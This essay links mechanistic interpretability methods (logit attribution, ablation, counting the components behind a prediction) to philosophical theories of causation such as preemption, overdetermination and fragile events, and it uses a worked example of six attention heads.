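# Exact Logits or the Top Token: What Counts as the Effect When Explaining a Language Model's Output

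## Logits, the top token and what it means to cause an output

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest case it outputs the token with the highest logit. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and computes a logit of 13.3 for "Paris" and 10 for "Rome", the second-highest token. It outputs "Paris". To find out why, a researcher switches off one small part of the network, which had been adding 2 to the logit for "Paris", and runs the model again. The logit for "Paris" falls to 11.3, which is still higher than 10, so the model still outputs "Paris".

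Whether that part of the network helped to cause the output depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the score of 13.3, the part clearly helped to cause it, since the score would have been 11.3 without it. If the output is the word "Paris", removing the part made no difference, and the researcher may get the same result for every other part. This problem comes up all the time in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations, because the standard experiment is to change one part and look at the output. Philosophers have argued for half a century about similar cases involving bottles and assassins.

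### How a logit adds up

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP each compute a new vector and add it to the existing one.

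Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) centred *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this running total, which they call the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. An attention layer's output is also a sum, with one vector for each head. In the usual description, the heads' results are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. This gives the same result because the matrix splits into one block per head.

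After the last layer, the network rescales the final sum (the "normalisation" step) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of a token is the dot product of the rescaled sum with that token's vector. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits up in the same way:

logit(t) = κ(c₁, t) + κ(c₂, t) + … + κ(cₙ, t), where κ(c, t) = (c · u(t)) / σ

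Here each c is the vector that one component added (the original token vector counts as one of these), u(t) is the unembedding vector of token t multiplied by the normalisation's learned weights, and σ is the overall size of the final sum, which the normalisation divides by. The term κ(c, t) is the contribution of component c to the logit of t, and it can be negative. A component can be a whole layer, a single head or something much smaller. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. A model built like GPT-2 small, one of OpenAI's early models, has 46,080 of these in total.

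The term σ is awkward because it depends on the whole sum, so changing one component changes σ and therefore every other component's contribution. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as zero-sum, because normalisation amplifies the other components when one shrinks. The usual remedy is to hold σ at its value from the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this and points out that each layer's effect on the logits then becomes linear.

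The sum is therefore an exact breakdown of the run that took place. It is less accurate as a forecast of what would happen without a given component, even if the other components' outputs stay the same. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They compared each head's contribution at fixed σ with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's vector from the final sum and recomputed σ. On average, the two differed by about 49 percent of the size of the true change. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without this kind of normalisation, which confirms that the normalisation causes the error.

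That error matters more for claims about exact logits than for claims about which token comes first. In models that use RMSNorm, the simpler and now common form of normalisation, σ divides all the logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order.

### From logits to a token

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one:

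p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σₛ exp(logit(s)), with s running over the whole vocabulary

Softmax keeps the order of the tokens, so the token with the highest logit, called the top token or argmax, also has the highest probability. A model that decodes greedily always outputs this token, while a model that samples picks a token at random according to the probabilities. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, logits of 13.3 and 10 would give them probabilities of about 96 and 4 percent. If the logit for "Paris" were 11.3 instead, the probabilities would be about 79 and 21 percent.

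Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A logit of 13.3 therefore means little on its own. The gap between two tokens' logits, here 3.3, has a fixed meaning and is called the logit difference or margin. When no particular second token is specified, a token's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. The top token changes exactly when its margin, measured this way, falls below zero.

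Researchers use logits, even though probabilities are easier to read, because contributions add up in logits, as in the sum above. They no longer add up after softmax, a limitation that *IG-Lens* (2026) tries to get around. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability, even though the component's contribution to the logit is the same in both cases.

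### Taking a component away

The experiment in the opening example is an ablation, which replaces a component's output and then lets the model run. Researchers replace it with zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another prompt, and Oskin remarks that nothing in the architecture makes one of these better than the others. When he ablated high-contributing components to see whether the prediction changed, the choice of replacement hardly mattered, and the three versions agreed to within seven percentage points. The choice matters more when most of the network is ablated and the few remaining components must produce the token alone.

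The choice of replacement activation also affects what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carried, which may include the fact that the sentence is in English. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps most of the other information.

Ablating a component can change the output in two ways. It removes the component's own vector from the final sum, and the resulting change in the logit is the direct effect. It also changes the input to later heads and MLPs, which alters what they add to the sum. The total effect is the whole change in the output from both. McGrath and colleagues, who take these terms from the statistics of causation, found that the total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect in the 7-billion-parameter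 model they studied, because later layers partly compensated for the removal, a phenomenon known as self-repair. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer ought to disrupt later layers as well.

### Dependence, and two ways for it to fail

The experiment relies on a theory of causation whose best-known version comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 he based it on what is now usually called counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, if c and e are distinct events that both happened, e depends on c if and only if e would not have happened had c not happened. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it, because causes can also work through chains. If e depends on an intermediate event that depends on c, then c causes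 e, even if e does not depend on c directly.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation without much thought about its known problems. He also sees why the theory appeals to researchers. A historian can't rerun the past without one of its events, so Lewis needed a theory of which possible worlds are most similar to ours to say what would have happened. Interpretability researchers can change an activation and run the model. They still face a smaller version of Lewis's problem, because they must decide whether to replace a removed head's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

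The theory's long-standing problem is redundancy, where an effect has more potential causes than are needed to produce it. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) divides these cases into two kinds.

An effect is overdetermined when several events count equally as its causes and it would have occurred even if any one of them had been absent. For example, two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it.

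In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. For example, one assassin shoots the dictator, and a second, who was taking aim, holds his fire when he sees the first shoot.

By the simple test of dependence, neither rock and neither assassin is a cause, because if you take one away, the other still breaks the bottle or kills the dictator. That is clearly wrong for the assassins, since the first one killed him, but it is hard to say what the right answer is for the rocks. Lewis thought one might call each rock a cause, or only the pair together, and he set such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. His work therefore offers no ready verdict on a network full of parallel contributions.

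### Six heads and one output

The full numbers for the opening case are invented and simpler than those in a real model. Six attention heads, H1 to H6, add to the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The rest of the network contributes 5.2 to "Paris" and 7 to "Rome", and all other tokens have much lower logits. Removing a head means setting its contribution to zero. This changes neither the normalisation scale nor the other heads' contributions, so each head's direct effect is also its total effect.

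| Head removed | It had added to Paris | It had added to Rome | Paris logit without it | Rome logit without it | Margin | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 13.3 | 10 | 3.3 | Paris |
| H1 | 2 | 0 | 11.3 | 10 | 1.3 | Paris |
| H2 | 2 | 0 | 11.3 | 10 | 1.3 | Paris |
| H3 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.8 | 10 | 1.8 | Paris |
| H4 | −0.5 | 0 | 13.8 | 10 | 3.8 | Paris |
| H5 | 0.1 | 0 | 13.2 | 10 | 3.2 | Paris |
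| H6 | 3 | 3 | 10.3 | 7 | 3.3 | Paris |

The Paris logit in every row below the first differs from the one in the first row, so it depends on all six heads, including H5, which adds almost nothing, and H4, which lowers it. The top token, shown in the last column, is the same in every row, so it doesn't depend on any single head. But removing all six together makes "Rome" the top token, with a logit of 7 against 5.2 for "Paris". The six heads are therefore a flipping set, which is a set whose joint removal changes the top token.

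Real models contain heads much like these. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how the open model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several mechanisms that each raise the logit of the right answer, most of which could not have produced that answer alone. Some heads respond to the subject, here the Colosseum, and raise the logits of facts about it. Others respond to the relation, "country of", and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. H6 is an idealised head of this second sort, and contributes equally to "Paris" and "Rome". The literature also describes heads that, like H4, lower the logit of the right answer. Oskin notes that, in measurements, a removal can halve the predicted token's logit without changing the top token.

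H1 and H2 resemble the two rocks in that they contribute equally and "Paris" survives the loss of either. But their contributions add up, so two contributions of 2 raise the logit by 4, whereas we ordinarily describe a bottle hit by two rocks as simply broken. Mueller notes this difference, writing that when several components of a network push towards the same effect, the result will often be additive and not truly redundant, so each component makes a measurable difference that ablation can find. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Whether the six heads are such a case depends on whether we take the effect to be the Paris logit or the top token, which the table shows in separate columns.

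Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using all-or-nothing measures such as the top token to search for the components that matter, because a component that contributes a lot can look irrelevant if its effect doesn't cross a threshold. But they grant that whether the model gets the answer right is, in some sense, what we care about. Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask how fragile an event is, meaning how small a change in its time or manner would have made it a different event.

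Further experiments on the six heads would add nothing to the table. Each head affected the logit of "Paris", but no head on its own affected whether "Paris" came first. Which of these facts determines what caused the output?

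## Fragile events and the trouble with individuating effects finely

David Lewis's best-known case of preemption raises the same question. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, and a moment later Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle had stood. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, clearly caused the shattering. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering does not depend on her throw.

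Chains of dependence deal with the two assassins but not with Suzy and Billy. Once the first assassin has fired and the second has held his fire, the dictator's death depends on the bullet in the air, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle, so if something had stopped her rock at any point in its flight, his would have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this late preemption. Yablo, in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, describes the general difficulty, which is that nothing in the successful chain happens late enough for the effect to depend on it.

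One could reply that without Suzy's throw, there would have been a different shattering. Billy's rock had its own weight, speed and spin, so the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. The shattering that actually happened would then not have happened without Suzy's throw, and the simple theory gives the right answer after all.

In Lewis's terms, this reply treats the shattering as a very fragile event. The fragility strategy is attractive because it leaves the definition of dependence unchanged and needs no special account of backups or interrupted processes. It requires only a strict view of what counts as the same event.

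Sometimes that view seems right. *Causation as Influence* gives the example of Ned Kelly, an Australian outlaw who was hanged in 1880. Someone might argue that nothing caused Kelly's death, since he would have died eventually anyway. Lewis thinks it is enough to reply that without the hanging, Kelly would have died a different death. He thinks the bottle is a harder case, because Suzy's absence would have changed the shattering so little.

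### How much can an event change?

We usually accept that an event could have happened somewhat later or differently and still have been the same event. In the longer version of *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis mentions recently postponing a seminar talk from October to December. The delay no doubt changed the discussion a good deal, but he postponed the talk instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very event to take place. If a talk delayed by two months is still the same event, it is hard to see why delaying a bottle's shattering by a fraction of a second would make it a different one.

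Lewis also accuses supporters of the fragility strategy of using a much stricter standard for what counts as the same event when they identify causes than when they talk about events in general. In general they say, like everyone else, that an event could have happened much later or quite differently. But they call Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering because, without it, the shattering would have happened very slightly later, which they say would make it a different event.

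Lewis holds that there is no determinate answer to how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. Suppose the seminar talk moves by an hour, then by two months, then gets a new topic and finally a new speaker. At some point it becomes a different talk, but we have never had to decide where. He thinks we can assume one answer in one conversation and another in the next without misusing the language. He adds in a footnote that philosophers seldom notice this problem, and cites Jonathan Bennett's 1988 book *Events and Their Names* as an exception.

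This is a problem for any theory that defines causation by whether an event would have occurred, even when there is no backup. Suzy's throw is not a cause if we use a loose standard for what counts as the same shattering, because the shattering would have occurred without her, but it is a cause if we use a strict standard, because that shattering would not have occurred. The verdict changes with how we count events, even though the rocks and the bottle are the same in both cases.

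### Paul's correction

In a 1998 paper that Lewis quotes, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that an event E depends causally on a distinct event C if and only if, without C, E would have happened later than it did or not at all. This gives the benefit of fragility without specifying how fragile events are.

This makes a proposition about the event fragile, rather than the event itself. Suppose the bottle shattered at exactly noon. We can allow that the shattering would have been the same event a second or even an hour later. But the proposition "the bottle shattered no later than noon" is fragile, because any delay would have made it false. It would have been false without Suzy's throw but still true without Billy's, so Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not. We don't have to decide whether a later shattering would have been the same event. Lewis calls this "when-on-whether" dependence,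 because when the bottle shattered depends on whether Suzy threw. The simple theory has only "whether-whether" dependence.

Under Paul's definition, an event depends on what hastens it but not on what delays it. If a doctor keeps a dying patient alive for another week, for example, the death does not depend on the treatment, because without it the patient would have died earlier. Bennett had defended this kind of asymmetry in 1987, as *Causation as Influence* notes, and gave it up in his book the following year. Lewis removed the asymmetry by changing "later" in Paul's definition to "at a different time", and Paul agreed with the change.

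On the amended definition, the doctor's treatment is one of the causes of the patient's death, which sounds odd. Lewis suggests why we hesitate to call it a cause. Something that delays an event often causes a later version of it by preventing an earlier one. If we overlook the possibility that it did both, we have to choose between causing and preventing, and we say it prevented the event.

Lewis then asked why differences in time should be special. Without the hanging, Kelly would have died at a different time and in a different manner, and both differences seemed to be reasons to call the hanging a cause of his death. Lewis therefore extended the definition so that E depends on C if, without C, E would have happened at another time, in another manner or not at all. A difference in how the glass broke now counts too, such as one caused by Billy's rock being heavier than Suzy's.

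Even this wording assumes that there is a line between an event happening differently and the event not happening. Lewis introduced the term "alteration" to avoid having to draw that line. An alteration of the shattering is either a maximally specific version of it or a maximally specific event that is similar but distinct, and he declined to say which alterations are versions and which are distinct events. Suzy's throw is a cause because, without it, the alteration that actually occurred would not have occurred. Everyone can agree on that, even if they disagree about how much later the shattering could have happened and still been the same event.

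### A flood of causes

Paul's correction answers the objection from ordinary talk, but a second objection applies to both the original strategy and the corrected one. If the exact time and manner of an effect matter, anything that changes them even slightly is a cause. Lewis's example is a poison that enters the blood more slowly on a full stomach. Without dinner, the victim would have died a little sooner, so the death at that exact time depends on the dinner as well as the poison. Gravity adds many more causes, since the pull of a distant planet very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock and therefore how the bottle shatters.

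Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, adds the example of a murder that an innocent bystander watches while a hound bays in the distance. Both contribute a little light or sound, which slightly affects exactly when and how the victim dies. By this test, Schaffer says, an event's causes include everything in its past from which light could have reached it. Bernstein, in *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence*, mentions a dog wagging its tail near the window that Suzy breaks (a bottle in other versions of the story).

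Perhaps the worst addition is Billy's rock. Its gravity pulls on Suzy's rock just as the planet's does, so the exact shattering depends on Billy's throw as well. The point of making the effect fragile was to count Suzy's throw as a cause and exclude Billy's, but on a strict reading both now qualify. Lewis eventually answered that Suzy's throw makes a much bigger difference than Billy's, which makes the distinction between them one of degree.

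### Defending fragility

Some philosophers think Lewis gave up on fragile events too easily. Williamson (2019), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that neither objection is persuasive. Against the first, he says that what people ordinarily say about events shouldn't decide a question in metaphysics. He also doubts that people have a view on the matter. A conductor who calls a postponed concert the same concert is thinking about whether the musicians are ready and the house is full. If philosophers pressed him, he might admit that the postponed concert would technically be a different event, but add that such distinctions aren't very useful.

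This reply is somewhat persuasive. A philosopher who applies the strict standard to every event, including concerts and seminars, avoids Lewis's charge of inconsistency, but must then say that Lewis never gave the talk he postponed and gave a different one in December. Williamson considers this odd but harmless. Anyone who disagrees can use Paul's version, which leads to the same conclusion about Suzy without this consequence.

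Williamson replies to the second objection that the simple theory already implied too many causes. A man with lung cancer would not have had it if he had no lungs, so by the simple theory his lungs caused his cancer, just as smoking did. Lewis's chains of dependence add many more causes. The man's parents caused his birth, which caused his lungs, so his parents caused his cancer, as did his grandparents. Williamson sees no reason to prefer these spurious causes to the breeze that slightly affects how a bottle breaks.

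Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, answers that this confuses causes with direct dependence. Suppose someone breaks a leg on a trampoline, goes to hospital and meets a future spouse there. It may seem odd to say that the trampoline caused the wedding, but much of the oddity goes away once we know the steps, each of which is a clear case of dependence. The breeze and the broken bottle have no steps between them, so if it seems wrong to call the breeze a cause, the problem must be the single link that connects them, and treating events as fragile creates endless links like that.

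Zolotarev also rejects the lungs example, because Lewis's theory applies only to distinct events and having lung cancer already includes having lungs. But he concedes that other examples still work. A fire depends on the oxygen in the air as well as on the match, though few people would say that the oxygen caused the fire. The simple theory therefore counts some spurious causes, and on this point the two papers differ mainly over whether it matters that fragility adds so many more.

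In his other argument, which does not depend on the number of causes, Zolotarev asks how fragile events are supposed to be. Williamson criticises Lewis's later theory for being imprecise, so he can't choose a different standard for each example. And since we can imagine late preemption among neurons or subatomic particles, the standard must be strict enough for those cases, which means that practically any difference makes a different event. But then the exact shattering depends on Billy's throw too, because his rock stirs the air and exerts a pull as it passes. The fragile version therefore wrongly counts both throws as causes, whereas the simple theory wrongly counted neither. Lewis had already listed Billy's rock among the spurious causes, but Zolotarev's argument shows that we can't avoid the problem by choosing a standard just strict enough to count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's.

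Williamson ends by preferring quasi-dependence, one of Lewis's earlier theories, which he thinks works whether or not events are fragile. On that theory, Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had been absent, the same throw and flight would have been a straightforward case of dependence.

A bolder option is to accept the result and deny that there was ever an asymmetry to explain. If every effect is fully fragile, Suzy and Billy are joint causes of the exact shattering, and neither is merely a backup. David Coady has defended the general conclusion that the simple theory needs no repair. The abstract of his dissertation, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), states that "There is no such thing as preemption" and that the simple theory conflicts with no intuition that deserves respect. He defended the theory again in a 2004 chapter, *Preempting Preemption*.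 Few have followed him. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, consider the simple theory refuted and cite their own 2025 work on why Coady's defence fails. The intuition he asks us to give up is strong, since Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

### Does overdetermination disappear?

Fragility looks more promising when two rocks hit a window at the same moment, so that neither is a mere backup. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination is impossible once we describe the effect in full. Schaffer reconstructs the argument with two premises, that the laws of nature are the actual ones and that events are as fragile as they can be. Under the actual laws, each rock affects how the window shatters, since each brings its own quantity of rock to the impact. If either rock had been missing, a different shattering would have occurred,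 so each is necessary for the one that did, just as a struck match and the oxygen around it are both necessary for a fire. On this view, what looks like overdetermination is ordinary joint causation, and we miss this because we describe the effect too loosely.

Schaffer agrees that the conclusion follows for the two rocks, but disputes the premises. If events are fully fragile, the bystander and the hound count as causes too. If we drop full fragility, the effect is just that the window breaks, and either rock would have been enough. Bernstein likewise writes that either rock alone could have shattered the window in "roughly" the way it occurred. Bunzl's argument works only if a shattering that happens in roughly the same way counts as a different event.

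Let E(1,1) be everything that happens to the window, in complete detail, when both rocks hit it, and let E(0,1) be everything that would have happened to it without the first rock. A description such as "the window shattered" covers many detailed outcomes, and a finer description covers fewer. Under a given description, the effect depends on the first rock if E(1,1) fits the description and E(0,1) does not. A fine enough description can therefore restore dependence if and only if E(1,1) and E(0,1) differ in some detail.

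Suppose two rocks hit a window together, each with a force of 5, and any force above 3 breaks it. With both rocks the force is 10, and without the first it is 5. The window breaks either way, but the force of the impact depends on both rocks because their forces add up.

This kind of overdetermination is very common. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had called it severely improbable, because two rocks can hit a window at once only by conspiracy or coincidence. Schaffer replies that one big rock is enough. If it flies north into the window, its eastern and western halves could each have broken the window alone, and they arrive together because they are parts of one rock. He takes the idea from J. L. Mackie, who described a sledgehammer flattening a chestnut. A lighter blow would have flattened it too, so part of the hammer-head was not needed. Every part of the hammer-head affected how hard the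 blow was, but some parts made no difference on their own to whether the chestnut was flattened.

In another of Schaffer's examples, two wizards each cast a spell to turn a prince into a frog at midnight. By the laws of magic, one spell produces exactly the same frog at exactly the same time as two would, so E(1,1) and E(0,1) are identical however finely we describe the frog. Bunzl excludes such cases by keeping to the actual laws, and Williamson likewise says only that two events can't independently bring about an identical effect "in our world, at least". Schaffer thinks this restriction is arbitrary, because any child who hears a fairy tale understands what a spell causes, and a theory of causation should explain what spells and rocks have in common.

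Similar cases arise without magic. Suppose a lamp lights when either of two switches is closed, and a regulator keeps its brightness constant. When both are closed, opening one makes no visible difference. A physicist might still detect a minute change in the wiring's temperature or the light's intensity, and treating effects as fully fragile would make that change count. But like the planet's effect on Suzy's rock, this dependence would come from incidental side effects and have nothing to do with how the switches light the lamp.

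The same difficulty affects late preemption. On the fragility account, Suzy's throw counted as a cause because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle later and differently, so the verdict depends on those differences. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* points out that such cases can be changed so that the effect would have come at the same time either way, for example by having Billy's rock speed up when Suzy's is missing. Paul's original definition then no longer counts Suzy's throw as a cause. Lewis's appeal to manner can still help if the rocks differ in weight or spin, but not if they are identical and follow the same path.

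Lewis himself considers a less extreme version, in which Suzy throws just before Billy and their rocks are almost alike. Her throw can then make as little difference as the causes we want to dismiss, or even less. But her rock still breaks the bottle, so she is as much a cause as before, even though Billy is now a better backup.

Schaffer's last example comes from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a person's mental state and the physical state of her brain are distinct, and each is enough to produce what she does next. Unlike the two rocks, they don't each supply a separate force, so there may be no combined total that a finer description of her behaviour would reveal. Whether mental and physical states are related in this way is a separate dispute, but Bunzl can't settle it by assuming that causes always add up.

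For ordinary rocks, Bunzl is right that a fine enough description turns overdetermination into joint causation, but such a description changes which effect is being explained. The owner of the window wants to know why it is broken, and she may not care about the exact force of the impact. Both rocks were needed for the glass to break in exactly the way it did, but the window would still have broken if only one vandal had thrown a rock.

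## The exact logit as the effect

Contributions to a logit add up like the forces on the window. In the Eiffel Tower example, the contributions of the six heads and the rest of the network sum to a logit of 13.3 for "Paris". If the effect is that exact logit, it is maximally fragile, because even a logit of 13.2 would have been a different effect. Every component whose absence would have changed the logit, even slightly, is then a cause.

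A logit is easier to study than a broken window because it is a single number, whereas nobody can list every detail of how the glass shattered. Researchers can use direct logit attribution to work out how much each component of the model added to the logit, without removing any components.

### Computing a contribution

To find H1's contribution, a researcher runs the model and records the vector that H1 adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Suppose this vector is (4, −2, 6), though real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. She divides it by σ, the size of the final sum in the same run. If σ is 3, the result is (1.33, −0.67, 2). She then takes the dot product of this result with the unembedding vector for "Paris", already multiplied by the normalisation's learned weights. If that vector is (1, 0.5, 0.5), H1 contributes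 1.33 − 0.33 + 1 = 2 to the logit for "Paris". If the vector for "Rome" is (1, 2, 0), H1 contributes 1.33 − 1.33 + 0 = 0 to the logit for "Rome".

Oskin first subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the token's own, so that a component gets no credit for raising every logit equally.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. One reason it gives for using logits is that they show negative contributions. If a component pushes the logit for "C" far below average, the probability of "C" may hardly change because it was already close to zero.

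The same researchers say these contributions can be interpreted causally only "loosely", and only if there is no normalisation. Baroni and colleagues' measurements showed that holding σ fixed can give a wrong estimate of what removing a head would do. The method also captures only direct effects, so it leaves out any component that affected the exact logit solely through other components.

### Six heads, six causes

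The logit for "Paris" depends on all six heads, so all six are causes of it. As a cause, H5, which added 0.1, differs from H1 only in how much it added.

H6 ranks first among the six heads, with a contribution of 3 to the logit for "Paris", though it contributed just as much to the logit for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit of a single answer can pick out components that simply contribute to many logits. Ranking H6 first is a mistake if the researcher wants to know why "Paris" beat "Rome", but it is correct if she wants to know why the logit for "Paris" was 13.3 and not 10.3.

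H4 is a cause even though it lowered the logit. Similarly, the doctor's treatment is a cause of the death it delayed, on Lewis's amended version of Paul's definition.

### Three counts for the same predictions

Real models have far more than six components. Oskin made most of his measurements on a baseline model that he trained himself, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. He also trained five variants that differ mainly in how their neurons turn inputs into outputs, and he applied the same method to twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. His figures come from a single-author preprint of September 2026.

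He lists MLP neurons and attention channels (64 per head) together because training fixes the vector that each one adds to the residual stream, and the prompt determines only the number that multiplies it. The baseline has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels in each layer, for a total of 46,080 components.

For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to the top token's logit and asked how many it takes to reach 90 percent of the total. The answer depends on what the total is:

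- The net count uses the signed sum of all contributions, so that negative ones cancel positive ones.
- The positive count uses the sum of the positive contributions alone.
- The absolute count ignores the signs and uses the sum of all the sizes.

Over 115 predictions, each of which the model gave a probability of at least 30 percent, the median numbers of components were 53, 11,974 and 23,971. These range from about 0.1 percent to just over half of the model's components. The contributions were the same in all three cases, so the difference came only from the change in the total.

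The six heads show why the counts can differ so much. Their contributions to "Paris" have a net sum of 8.1, a positive sum of 8.6 and an absolute sum of 9.1. It takes four heads to reach 90 percent of any of these totals. Now suppose the model also has 2,000 tiny components, of which half add 0.05 each to the "Paris" logit and half subtract 0.05 each. They cancel exactly, so the logit is still 13.3 and the net sum is still 8.1. But the positive sum rises to 58.6 and the absolute sum to 109.1, and most of both now comes from the tiny components.

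| Count | Total for six heads | Components needed | Total with 2,000 more | Components needed | Median in the baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 8.1 | 4 | 8.1 | 4 | 53 |
| Positive | 8.6 | 4 | 58.6 | 888 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 9.1 | 4 | 109.1 | 1,788 | 23,971 |

Contributions in real models cancel on a similar scale. In the baseline, the negative contributions to a predicted token typically totaled twenty times the net sum, and the median across all eighteen models was seven times. When the negative contributions total seven times the net sum, the positive ones total eight times, and the model's prediction depends on the difference.

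The gap between the counts appears in every model Oskin examined. In the twelve models from other developers, the net count ranged from 31 components in the smaller OPT model to 330 in Mistral 7B, while the absolute count ranged from 3,291 to 210,394. The absolute count was at least a hundred times the net count in each.

### Do opposing contributions belong in the count?

The absolute count treats components that lowered the logit as being as relevant as those that raised it. The positive count leaves out the components that lowered the logit, but includes all the support from the others, even the part that was cancelled. The net count first subtracts the opposing contributions from the supporting ones, so a researcher who uses it is asking which components account for the remaining support.

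If the effect is the exact logit, the absolute count fits it best. The logit would have been different without H4, so H4 belongs on the list. Oskin rejects the large counts as wrong, but he wants to know which components produced the prediction, which is a narrower question than why the logit had its exact value.

For that narrower question, he has good evidence that the net matters. He compared pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led a model to different confident predictions. Where a token lost, its negative contributions were 86 to 96 percent as large as its positive ones, depending on the model. The figures were nearly identical for other candidate tokens, so the opposing components don't seem to single out the losing token. Most of the support is unspecific too. The runner-up received 94 to 99 percent as much positive contribution as the winner but only 63 to 84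 percent as much net contribution, and a random token received no net contribution. The winner therefore differs from the other tokens mostly in its net contribution.

Crediting the net to the 53 largest contributors is harder to justify. Suppose a company takes in 21 million dollars from its customers, spends 20 million and makes a profit of 1 million. If its largest customers paid 0.9 million between them, that equals 90 percent of the profit, but so does 0.9 million from any other group of customers, and the accounts don't show whose money covered the costs. The figures for the baseline are in roughly the same proportion, so the top 53 components supply only about 4 percent of all the positive contributions. Using the net count amounts to assuming that the opposing contributions cancelled only the other components' positive contributions.

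Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem, which they call unsolved, in judging whether a set of components explains a behaviour. If the set includes half of the components that help and none of those that hurt, it may seem to account for all of the model's performance or more.

The net sum can also be unusable as a total. In one of the five baseline models that trained successfully, four attention channels in the second layer added almost the same large vectors at every position in the text. The net count fell to one or two components, and the net sum was negative for 39 percent of the pairs of passages, so taking 90 percent of it was meaningless. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose back to 94.

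### Small contributions and spurious causes

Lewis objected that treating effects as fragile turns dinners and distant planets into causes. If the effect is the exact logit, nearly all of the baseline's 46,080 components count as causes of it. Are these causes spurious in the same way?

The cases differ in how the causes act. A planet affects the bottle through its gravity, while Suzy's rock hits it, so we can set the planet aside because it has a different kind of effect. Components that write to a logit all act in the same way, by adding a vector to the same sum. H5's contribution of 0.1 differs from H1's contribution of 2 only in size, so size is the only reason we could give for setting it aside.

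Small contributions to a logit also matter together, unlike the minor influences in Lewis's examples. If we took away the dinner, the breeze and every distant planet, a poisoned man would still die and a bottle hit by a rock would still break, in almost the same way. But if we remove the 1,000 components that each subtract 0.05 from the logit for "Paris", the logit rises from 13.3 to 63.3. Removing any one of them would change it by only 0.05, yet together they have a larger effect than all six heads. A better comparison is the exact number of votes a candidate receives, which depends on every ballot for her, and nobody would call one of those ballots a spurious cause of the total.

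However, some of what the components add is a background condition, like gravity, because they would add it whatever the prompt was. Oskin split each component's output into its average over many positions in text and its deviation from that average at each position. The averages made up about three quarters of the total size of the contributions in the baseline, about half in GPT-2, and about a quarter in two newer models, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

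Whether an ablation counts such a component as a cause depends on what replaces its output. Replacing it with zero changes the logit, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the component was already producing its average. Using averages can therefore exclude background conditions without excluding contributions just because they are small. Many causes still remain, though. When Oskin removed the constant part from his comparison of losing tokens, the positive and negative contributions still cancelled almost as completely as before.

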